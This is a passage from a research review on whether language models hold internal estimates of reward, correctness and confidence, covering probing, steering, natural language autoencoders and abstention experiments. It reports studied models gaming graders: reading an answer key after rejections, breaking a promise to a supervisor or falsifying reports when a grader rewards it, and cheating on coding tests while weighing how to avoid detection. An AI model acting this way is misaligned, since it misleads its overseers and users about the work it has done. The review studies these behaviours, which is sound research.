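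General positivity easily explains the emotional vocabulary and the self-reports. It can explain the correctness result only if "positive" is stretched to include being correct, since a wrong sum is no more negative in tone than a right one. That broader meaning differs little from a general sense of good and bad. The cases below would separate the three readings.

| Case | Expected reward | Goal progress | General positivity |
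|---|---|---|---|
| Good tile worth 5 points instead of 20 | Lower | About the same | About the same |
| Correct answer to a question about a massacre | High | High | Low |
| Correct answer that the grader will reject | Low | High, if the goal is to be correct | No clear prediction |

### Following the attempt and the reward

The maze offers little independent evidence on test 3. The axis separates moves toward Gold from moves toward Mold in trained models, but Han and colleagues built it from such moves. A similar direction, from *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), gives a better view of what happens within an attempt. Jiang and colleagues had Claude write 300 conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each try. They ran these through Qwen3-8B and looked at the first paragraph after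 the assistant had worked out the rule. The value axis is the average activation after the word that satisfies the rule, minus the average before it.

On problems from AIME, activity along this axis dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Attempts that included backtracking also scored lower overall than attempts of similar length that didn't. Test 3 requires this kind of movement, but the drop shows only that the model was about to change course. Sampling continuations from just before and just after the drop would show whether the model's chances of solving the problem had fallen.

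Results on code raise doubt about whether the axis tracks success. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with altered copies. Values on the axis were higher for the originals on average, but renaming variables to single letters lowered the value more reliably than introducing a logical bug did. Renaming variables doesn't change a program's chance of passing a test, so the axis may partly measure how closely the text resembles what the model would have written.

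Test 4 requires cases where reward and correctness conflict. In the maze, no tile is true or false, and on the exam questions Han and colleagues only compared right answers with wrong ones. The results show that the axis can follow an arbitrary target and can follow correctness, but they don't show which one it follows when the two conflict.

Jiang and colleagues come somewhat closer. They used DPO to train 50 models, each to pick one favored word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The favored word had the highest value in 21 percent of trials before training and 36 percent after. Its value also rose in ordinary sentences, by about 25 times as much as the value of control words. Telling the models to use their favored word when naming variables made them write fewer comments in their code, as steering toward high value does. So training can raise the internal value of something unrelated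 to whether an answer is right.

However, DPO also makes the favored word more likely, so the resemblance explanation accounts for this result too. The effect also doesn't always extend to the rewarded object. Han thinks maze-trained models probably don't "like" the Gold emoji outside the maze, but hasn't studied this rigorously.

### Steering and ordinary setbacks

The case is strongest on test 5, because steering toward Mold increases both backtracking and refusal, as a lower estimate of success should. Steering along the value axis gave a similar result on AIME problems, where steering toward low value increased backtracking and steering toward high value reduced it. High-value steering also made Qwen3-8B more likely to say yes when Jiang and colleagues asked whether an unfinished solution would turn out correct. It made the model less likely to say yes when they asked whether the solution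 would be incorrect, which a general tendency to agree can't explain.

These effects resemble those of Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction. They are much closer to what test 5 requires than the collapse in arithmetic that Xu and colleagues saw after zeroing their value neurons. But the Mold vector also changes the mood of the text. A model steered to write gloomily might doubt itself and refuse requests because gloomy writers do, without using any estimate of success.

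Steering can also exaggerate the effect a direction has in normal use. In experiments by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, which Jhaveri and colleagues discuss, steering along a "pain" direction raised harmful choices from 0–4 percent to 25–75 percent. But when ordinary text raised activity along the same direction, the model never made the harmful choice.

For this reason, Jhaveri and colleagues propose stricter conditions for attributing a welfare state to a model. Several measures should agree, and the state should predict behavior outside the situation that produced it. If researchers fine-tune a model to change the state, the fine-tuned model should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation history. Otherwise, any difference between them might come only from what each had written earlier.

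Jhaveri and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B by rejecting its answers, without directly editing its activations. Several indicators of frustration rose, and the model broke the rules by reading an answer key 38 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning it on its own narrated solutions lowered frustration and rule-breaking, even with identical histories. They call these results preliminary.

Repeated rejection is also evidence that honest attempts aren't working, so a model that estimates its chances well would have a reason to look for another way to pass. To test whether this behavior depends on the axis, an experimenter could remove the axis from the activations while rejecting the model's answers. If the model then stopped turning to the answer key but could still solve the problems, the axis would meet the requirement of test 5 under ordinary conditions.

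## Predicting what the grader will reward

The maze experiment left open whether an internal signal follows reward or correctness when the two conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with such a conflict. The user asks for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. This version came from late in a reinforcement-learning run that trained its capabilities and included no safety training.

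For that answer, a correctness probe should read close to 0 and a reward predictor close to 1. The forecasts differ too, since a model that gives an even number 80 percent of the time on this prompt has a 0.2 chance of being right but an expected reward of 0.8. If an experimenter mixes such tasks equally with ordinary ones, and half the answers to each kind of task are right, even a perfect correctness probe would predict reward with an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

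A model could also know several different things about its grader, and only one of them is an estimate of value.

| What the model represents | In the odd-number task | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| That a grader exists | Something will score the reply | Remove the grader from the prompt |
| What the grader wants | Even numbers | Have the grader reward odd numbers instead |
| How much it will pay | An expected score of 0.8 | Make an even number worth half as much |

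Knowing what the grader wants is enough to choose the rewarded answer.

### Feedback recovered from small tuned models

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to read a reward signal from tuned models in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They used PPO to train three models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was the sum of the word ratings in a text, divided by 5 and capped at 10 in either direction. The ratings came from a lexicon in which people had rated words from −4 to +4, so the experimenters knew exactly how much each word added to the reward. "Great", for example, has a rating of 3.1 and adds 0.62.

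Marks and colleagues trained the probe on distances between activations, not on these ratings. They wrote sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" or "awful", and measured how far the activations for the positive and negative words were from those for the neutral word. The probe, a linear regression, learned to predict this distance, with a plus sign for positive words and a minus sign for negative ones. Its inputs were activations from five layers, after sparse autoencoders had processed them. If the model had stored the reward, words with higher rewards should have been further from neutral.

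They compared the predictions with the lexicon using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.04, 0.09 and 0.02 for the three models. Even at 0.09, the probe ordered only about 55 percent of pairs correctly, and the other two values could easily be due to chance.

The probe did much better at predicting the sign, getting it right for 76 to 82 percent of positive words and 84 to 92 percent of negative ones. The two results are hard to reconcile. If positive and negative words were equally common, the best model's sign accuracy should give a tau of at least 0.25 or so, even if the probe couldn't order the words within each group. Perhaps most of the words in the tau comparison had the same sign. Marks and colleagues suggest that a linear regression may be unable to recover such detailed rewards from five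 layers. The models may also have failed to learn these rewards, since the predictions were more accurate for words that the tuned model wrote more often.

The team used DPO to tune four models toward either helpful and harmless answers or toxic ones, and had another language model rewrite texts into better and worse versions. The logistic regression probes had a coarser target, telling the versions apart, and were right at least 99.8 percent of the time.

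The probes' success doesn't show that the models stored a score. The probes did as well when training favored toxicity as when it discouraged it, but the researchers swapped the labels between the two tasks, so a probe that only detected toxic text would succeed at both. Fitting the same probes to the models before tuning would show whether tuning added anything.

The ablation experiment didn't show that the models store a prediction of their reward either. When the team switched off features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the film-review task, average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. Removing some of a model's sentiment features may make its reviews less positive whether or not it predicts its reward.

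### Preferences that change with the prompt

A detector of fixed good and bad qualities should fail when the context changes what counts as good. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) tests this in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The researchers repeatedly gave the model two tasks and let it choose one to complete. They then fitted a utility μ to each of 10,000 tasks so that

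P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A task whose utility is one unit higher wins about 84 percent of the time.

A linear probe on the activation at the end of a single-task prompt predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.86, or 0.82 when the topic was also new. The same kind of probe reached 0.63 on the base model, before any instruction tuning. A probe on ordinary text embeddings reached only 0.35 on new topics, so the activations contained more than information about each task's topic.

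The researchers then changed the preferences with system prompts, for example by telling the model that it hated cheese. On tasks about the topics in these prompts, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. They also fitted new utilities under each prompt. These were almost uncorrelated with the original ones (0.11), but the original probe, applied to activations computed under the new prompt, still predicted them with a correlation of 0.63. In another test, changing one sentence of a ten-sentence biography led the probe to rank the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

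Test 4 requires a probe to follow reward much as this one follows preference. But when the model played a sadist who liked harmful requests best, this probe's correlation with the sadist's choices fell to −0.16. A probe trained on a villain persona predicted those choices much better, with a correlation of 0.68. So the direction fitted to the default assistant doesn't represent the preferences of every character the model plays.

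A preference for a task also differs from the reward expected on it. The model strongly preferred mathematics, but a value estimate should be higher for the mathematics problems the model usually solves than for those it usually fails. To separate preference from expected reward, researchers could measure the model's success rate on each problem and check whether the probe still predicted its choices among problems it solved equally often.

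Steering provides modest evidence that the model uses this direction. In 300 pairs where the model had no clear favorite, the researchers added the direction at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. This shifted the probability of choosing the first task by about 17 percent, while random directions had no effect on average. Steering also raised the model's rating of a single task in two of three answer formats, but only when the researchers applied it after the task rather than on the task's own words.

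For test 5, this shows that the direction affects which task the model picks. The researchers didn't test whether it also affects when the model stops, rechecks or gives up on a task.

### Activations in words

Like sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need the researcher to label a property in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA starts as two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average of

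‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the squared error as its reward.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, since the two copies could develop a private code. The team therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later added a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. The rebuilt activations explained about 30 to 40 percent of the variance after the first stage and 60 to 80 percent after full training.

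The descriptions still contain false claims. For a text about a royal dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually get the theme right and the details wrong, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. One mention of a grader is therefore weak evidence. The verbalizer is also a capable language model that first learned by summarizing text. It might recognize a coding exercise from the activation and add that someone will grade it, because coding exercises usually are graded.

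NLAs are also poorly suited to finding a value estimate, because it is a single number. If expected reward accounted for 0.1 percent of the variance in the activations, the verbalizer could leave it out and the reconstruction would barely get worse. An activation may therefore encode an expected score even if its description doesn't include one.

Researchers can test a description of an activation by editing it, running both versions through the reconstructor, and using the difference between the resulting activations as a steering vector. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped its original rhyme about half the time. In a toy setting, they used the same method to change which responses the model predicted would be rewarded. This suggests that the model represents what a grader rewards in a form that researchers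 can edit. The result would be evidence about value only if an edit could also change how much reward the model predicted.

### Unspoken awareness of graders

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for reasoning about graders that a model doesn't write down. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's pre-release tests, covers unspoken grader awareness during training. In one case where the model cheated on a training task, the NLA descriptions showed that it was considering how to avoid detection.

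A model can show awareness of grading even when nothing in the prompt suggests it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used a monitor that reads activations on Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of this awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. These included episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) separates nominal awareness, a passive assumption that something will grade the work, from exploitative awareness, in which the model seems to choose its actions to satisfy the grader. Most cases were nominal, and both kinds were considerably more common in coding environments where a model could easily exploit the grader.

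Linear probes supported these findings. Within the easily exploited environments, they gave higher readings on transcripts the NLA had marked as grader-aware. Anthropic also searched for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders but couldn't measure it. Its researchers suspect the autoencoders lacked the relevant features or the method used to interpret their features was inadequate.

To test whether grader awareness affects behavior, Anthropic steered the model against three grader-awareness vectors. The model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders seemed to encourage. Anthropic saw no severe increase in misaligned behavior. But grader awareness wasn't the only cause of these habits. Making the training environments look more like real use changed some coding habits significantly but reduced grader awareness only modestly, if at all.

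The fall in reward doesn't show that the vectors contain an estimate of reward. If a grader favors tidy formatting, a model that stops formatting tidily will lose points whether or not it was predicting its score. The steering result is consistent with the vectors representing what graders reward. To pass test 5, steering would have to change how the model responds to its chances of reward.

Another finding from Fable 5 comes closer to test 4. Højmark and colleagues report that linear probes show the model represents more and less exploitable environments differently, and that this difference grows during training. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of problems in both kinds of environment, but gets full marks on 90 percent in the more exploitable kind. Its expected correctness is 0.3 in both, but its expected reward is 0.9 in the more exploitable kind and 0.3 in the less exploitable kind.

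The probes could be detecting that difference in reward, or they could be detecting a property of the environment, such as how it tests answers, without the model having worked out how that property affects its reward. One way to tell would be to compare exploitable environments where the model usually gets full marks with equally exploitable ones where it rarely does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter account of Anthropic's findings, describing them as evidence of grader awareness and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

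### Contrastive beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they changed those beliefs by fine-tuning the model on about 4,600 artificial memos, articles and other texts for each belief. One set, for example, was written as though OpenAI's code grader rewarded double quotation marks. The texts described what the grader rewarded but not how models behaved, so the model couldn't learn the response by imitation. The team didn't put the claim in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize that it was being tested.

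Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotes, it may infer that users like them too and use them to please the user. The team therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy the grader prefers feature f and the user prefers the alternative, and in the other copy the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

gap = rate of f (grader prefers f) − rate of f (user prefers f).

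The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the user, and 0 for one that ignores both. The team also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from the o3 run, using three harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew in the grader's favor, while the gaps between pairs of rivals changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints therefore hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

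The effect was larger when the test involved honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
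|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model can avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern.

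The method also worked on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used RLVR to train two models that learned to pass coding tests without doing the intended task. The average gap in the grader's favor on the choice between two ways of building a list was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the leadership or the user, the method usually identified the right target, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests.

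The rise across the o3 run is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior follow a grader's preferences, though it comes from one run and mostly short coding tasks. It is weaker evidence that models internally predict what the grader will reward, because Højmark and colleagues studied the models' actions and written reasoning, not their activations.

In follow-up analyses, they checked whether later checkpoints simply remembered the documents better. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly. But during the tasks, later checkpoints mentioned the authorities' preferences more often. In the longest reasoning traces from ten of the tests, the rate rose from about 1 percent at the early checkpoint to 11 percent at the late one.

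The gap still rose when the team kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. But on those ten tests, this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers. It may also favor answers in which the model mentioned a preference because it was about to act on it. The gap also rose among reasoning traces of similar length.

Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints associate coding with graders more closely than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't run that experiment.

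A different analysis shows why a model's answers can be a misleading guide to what it has learned. The team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which leadership favored one way of building lists and European law favored the other. The model correctly answered 99 percent of questions about leadership's position, but only 31 percent of questions about the law's. In 18 percent of its answers about the law, it recalled both positions and then gave leadership's anyway. When the team trained it only on the documents about the law, it answered almost every question correctly. A probe on the activations might have detected the law's position even when the model answered incorrectly.

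On test 4, the o3 results show that the model's choices follow the reward when it conflicts with what users or developers want. An internal estimate of the reward might be driving those choices, but we can't tell from the choices alone.

### Automated and human graders

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that directly changed activations related to grading. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would check the answer, and the other said that a person would evaluate it. The researchers averaged the differences in activations at the end of the paired prompts and added the average to one layer while the model ran.

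Steering toward automated grading made the model more likely to take harmful actions in two of three staged workplace scenarios. In text-based games, it sought more power but deceived other characters less. On a truthfulness test, it gave more answers that it knew to be false. In some of these cases, the model reasoned that the question came from a trivia test and that a common misconception was probably the expected answer. It was then choosing between the truth and the answer it thought the grader would accept, which is the kind of conflict that test 4 needs.

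Steering toward human grading often had the opposite effect. On tasks with a flawed scoring rule, the model became more willing to write a better answer that would score lower. But on a set of impossible coding tasks it cheated more, which the researchers hadn't expected. Steering in either direction had no clear effect on how often it refused harmful requests.

The prompts also changed both the grader and the criterion, since the script checked whether the answer was correct while the person judged its overall quality. In the comments on the post, a reader tested the two changes separately and added a random vector as a control. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for steering toward human grading or quality, and the second is for steering toward automated grading or correctness.

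| Vector, at low strength | Harmful actions in one scenario | Extent to which the scoring rule beats quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 13 / 23 |
| Machine versus human only | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 |
| Correctness versus quality only | 56% / 78% | 18 / 15 |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 18 / 17 |

The tendency to follow a scoring rule seems to depend on who is grading, while the harmful actions depend more on what the grader is looking for. The figures for harmful actions are not robust, though, because in another scenario even the random vector produced a 46-point difference between its two directions at three times this strength.

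The researchers also compared prompts with no grader to prompts with each kind of grader, which gave two vectors. These pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, possibly because both represent the presence of a grader. Using one of them to steer away from human grading didn't increase harmful actions in the workplace scenarios, so the increase seen in those scenarios seems to come from automated grading in particular.

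The researchers think the original vector changes the model's persona more broadly. If it changed only the model's expectations about reward, it should not increase harmful actions that no plausible grader would reward. The effects on truthfulness and scoring rules could still come from such expectations. But the prompts specify the kind of grader and what it checks, not how likely the model is to score well, so Test 5 needs a vector that represents a high or low expected score from the same grader.

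### Varying the payment

The film-review experiment is the only one here in which researchers compared a probe with graded rewards, and the probe recovered almost nothing about their size. GRPO does little to teach a model about reward size. If every reward for a problem is halved, the group mean and standard deviation are too, so the advantages stay the same. A model would have to learn the amounts from a prompt or from documents. Even with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, it could learn the probability that the grader will accept an answer, which is the value.

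No internal estimate in these experiments has passed test 4. The preference probe's output changes with context, but it tracks something other than expected reward. The o3 checkpoints respond to what the grader rewards, but this doesn't show how much reward they expect. Researchers could test for a reward estimate directly by fitting a probe to the grader's marks on ordinary problems, then applying it unchanged to the same written answer under two graders, one that accepts the answer and one that rejects it. The estimate should be higher under the first grader, and it should fall by half if the reward for acceptance is cut from 1 to 0.5.

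The models that Yeung and Ramaswamy trained on a probe's score would be useful subjects, because many of their wrong solutions earned high rewards. Models trained with a language-model judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers would also be useful.

If a probe passed, steering along its direction would be a version of test 5. Suppose the model has written a correct answer that the grader will reject. Raising the reward estimate should make the model more likely to submit the answer unchanged, and lowering it should make the model look for a version the grader will accept. Neither change should affect the model's judgment of whether the answer is correct.

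## Internal confidence and the decision to abstain

When Yeung and Ramaswamy steered a model along a correctness probe, its accuracy barely changed. But a model's estimate of its own success should mainly affect whether it answers at all, so abstention is a better place to look for an effect.

Suppose a right answer pays 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

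p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

on average, so the model should answer when p is above one half. If a wrong answer costs 3 instead of 1, it should answer only when p is above three quarters. A model with a 60 percent chance should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

Abstaining earns a fixed reward, so the decision to abstain depends on the size of the expected reward for answering, not just on which answer has the higher expected reward. But a model could abstain fairly well by habit, for example by declining questions about obscure people, so good abstention alone doesn't show that the model estimates its own success.

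### From confidence to a threshold

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied abstention in four phases, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and told the models to reply with a single digit, which left little or no room for written reasoning.

In the first phase, the models could not abstain. The team recorded each model's token confidence, which is the probability it gave to the digit it chose. This measure was overconfident, so they rescaled it using 1,000 other questions. With only two options, GPT-4o's correction would turn a probability of 98 percent into about 72 percent. Separately, they showed each model its answer and asked it how likely that answer was to be right. Token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than this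 stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75 compared with 0.53 to 0.60.

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions and got 69.1 percent of the rest right, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer everything. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60 percent of the questions it skipped. If a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, it would have averaged 0.17 per question, compared with 0.27 for answering everything. Abstaining so often wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the prompt encouraged caution without specifying a penalty for errors.

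Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the token confidence C measured in the first phase. In its simplest form,

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁·C))).

The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence C equals −β₀/β₁, which serves as its implicit threshold. For a question of average difficulty, the threshold was 38 percent in Gemma, 68 percent in Qwen and 74 percent in DeepSeek. For GPT-4o, the paper reports 77 percent and attributes it to the fit that uses only confidence. But the coefficients listed for that fit, 2.746 and −4.871, give 56 percent. A larger fit that includes difficulty and other features of the question gives about 77 percent.

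In that larger fit, confidence had about nine times the effect of difficulty, which the team measured as GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled. GPT-4o's abstentions therefore depended more on its confidence at the time than on how often it usually answered the question correctly. But confidence left most of the variation unexplained, as the confidence-only fit had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average abstention rate.

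### Steering Gemma toward and away from abstention

To find out whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B in the third phase. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstain option available and ranked them by a margin,

m = (confidence in the best answer) − (confidence in abstaining).

The researchers computed a steering vector by taking the average activation on 25 high-margin questions and subtracting the average on 25 low-margin ones. On 500 other questions, they added this vector to the activation at the last token of the prompt, at no more than 6 percent of the activation's usual size.

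Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of these questions. At the strongest settings, it abstained on 66.5 percent when steered toward low confidence and 7.0 percent when steered toward high confidence. As with Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction, reversing the steering reverses the effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely cause. The maze vectors also changed confidence and refusals, but this experiment measures the choice to answer much more directly.

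Steering had a small effect on accuracy. Gemma got 59.2 percent of its answers right at the low-confidence setting and 53.7 percent at the high-confidence setting. These figures imply that about 51 percent of the extra answers it gave at the high-confidence setting were right. The answers Gemma dropped at the low-confidence setting were slightly less likely to be right than those it kept, but whether it abstained was only loosely related to whether it would have been right.

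### What the mediation analysis can show

Steering might reduce abstention by raising Gemma's confidence or by lowering the threshold it applies to that confidence. A mediation analysis is meant to divide the total effect between these routes. For each route, it multiplies the effect of steering on an intermediate quantity by the effect of that quantity on abstention.

For the confidence route, the intermediate quantity was the change in the margin m. One unit of steering raised it by 0.107, and each unit of margin lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product is −0.55, or 67 percent of the total effect of −0.82. For the threshold route, the team compared how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence with and without steering. This route accounted for 26 percent. They conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence. (A direct effect of −0.32 also remained.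 The parts don't add up exactly because the model of abstention is not linear.)

However, the margin m almost defines the outcome. Gemma always chose the most likely option, so it abstained when abstaining had a higher probability than the best answer, which is when m is negative. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.40 and abstaining has 0.30. A vector that only favors the digit 5 might change these to 0.35 and 0.39. Gemma would now abstain, and the analysis would record a 0.14 fall in confidence, even though Gemma's estimate of whether the answer was right had not changed.

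The same objection applies to the steering vector, because the team built it from the margin too. Average confidence in abstaining was 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group, so the vector may partly push the choice directly. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a steering vector should come from the setting in which it will be used, where confidence is already part of the decision. They also used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the vector doesn't simply contrast answers with abstentions or right answers with wrong ones. That helps, but the vector still contrasts questions on which Gemma came close to abstaining with questions on which it didn't. A vector built from the first phase, when Gemma couldn't abstain, would avoid the problem.

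### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the models were instructed to answer only if they were more than T percent confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. If a model follows this rule exactly, a 10-point rise in its confidence offsets a 10-point rise in T. The measured offset was about 7 points in Gemma, 11 in DeepSeek, 15 in Qwen and 18 in GPT-4o.

All four models abstained more as the threshold T rose and less as their confidence rose, as the payoff rule predicts. But Gemma hardly abstained with the original prompt, so the team tried 20 rewordings and used one that made it abstain every time at T = 100. Raising T improved accuracy only slightly. In GPT-4o, each 10-point rise in T raised the accuracy of the answers it still gave by about 1.1 percentage points.

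This phase varied the instructions rather than intervening on the activations, so it shows that the models can weigh confidence against a stated standard, but not what that confidence represents. A further analysis of Gemma suggests that the confidence is not a good estimate of correctness. A probe on activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the team controlled for token confidence and stated confidence, the probe's score predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). Other information in the same activations still predicted abstention after the same adjustment (AUROC 0.77), but Kumaran and colleagues don't know what that information is.

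### Stated confidence and commitment

A follow-up by the first author, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, looks more closely at stated confidence. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

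gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness.

The gap between how well stated confidence predicted abstention and how well it predicted correctness averaged +0.16 across eight models, four of which reasoned at length before answering. For token confidence, this gap was almost zero in the four models that answered without reasoning.

A positive gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model abstained whenever its estimated chance of success was below one half, that estimate would predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It would predict correctness less well, because an answer with a 70 percent chance of being correct is wrong 30 percent of the time.

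Kumaran tries to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that token confidence can predict. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran takes this as evidence that stated confidence contains a separate readiness to commit to the answer.

However, a poor estimate of success would give the same result if the model acted on it. Suppose a model overrates its knowledge of opera. It reports 90 percent confidence in answers that are right half the time and commits to them. The excess confidence predicts commitment but not correctness, although the model is still acting on how likely it thinks it is to be right. Kumaran allows that an inaccurate subjective estimate can still count as confidence. A bad estimate that guides behavior would be enough for test 5, but a readiness to commit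 that is unrelated to expected success would not.

The activations show a similar split. Kumaran fitted probes to Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. The probes predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Their directions were almost at right angles (a cosine of −0.01). This may be weak evidence about how Gemma 4 organizes the two, because a weak probe's direction is partly noise, and a noisy direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost any other. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC was only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the signal appears after the model answers.

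Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 using activations recorded before the option to abstain appeared, which largely answers the objection to the earlier vector. Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token confidence, then removed from each the part it shared with the other to separate their effects. Steering toward lower stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering toward higher stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15 percent of questions to begin with. The token-confidence vector also changed how often the model abstained. This result matters more for test 5, because token confidence is more closely tied to correctness than stated confidence is.

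### A probe rule that matches reinforcement learning

Unlike these experiments, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models to abstain. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on short factual questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. These rewards are the earlier payoffs on a different scale, so answering is again worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds one half.

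They also tried a rule that needs no change to the model. They fitted a probe to the untrained model's activations at the end of each of 750 training prompts to predict whether the model's usual answer would be right. On new questions, the rule was to answer if the probe gave at least a 50 percent chance of a right answer and to abstain otherwise. The table gives the average reward on new questions, multiplied by 100.

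| | Qwen, PopQA | Qwen, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA | Llama, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.3 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| Untrained model with the probe rule | 71.6 | 69.6 | 83.4 | 81.3 |
| RL with the answer key | 71.4 | 69.3 | 83.7 | 81.0 |
| Abstaining on exactly the wrong answers | 79.2 | 80.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 |

The probe rule and reinforcement learning scored within 0.3 points of each other in all four cases. On a third question set, NQ-open, the probe rule scored four to six points higher. But the NQ-open answer key rejects more than a third of right answers, and the probe was trained on labels that Yue and Vance had checked more carefully.

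So the untrained activations already contained enough information to abstain as well as the trained model does. Another result supports this. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model, then rewarded the model for giving the majority answer, or for abstaining if fewer than 20 samples agreed. Training with this reward, which used no correct answers, worked about as well as training with the answer key, on average across the two models and three question sets. They conclude that training compresses the model's uncertainty, which would otherwise take many samples to measure, into a single pass.

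### An existing signal or a new rule

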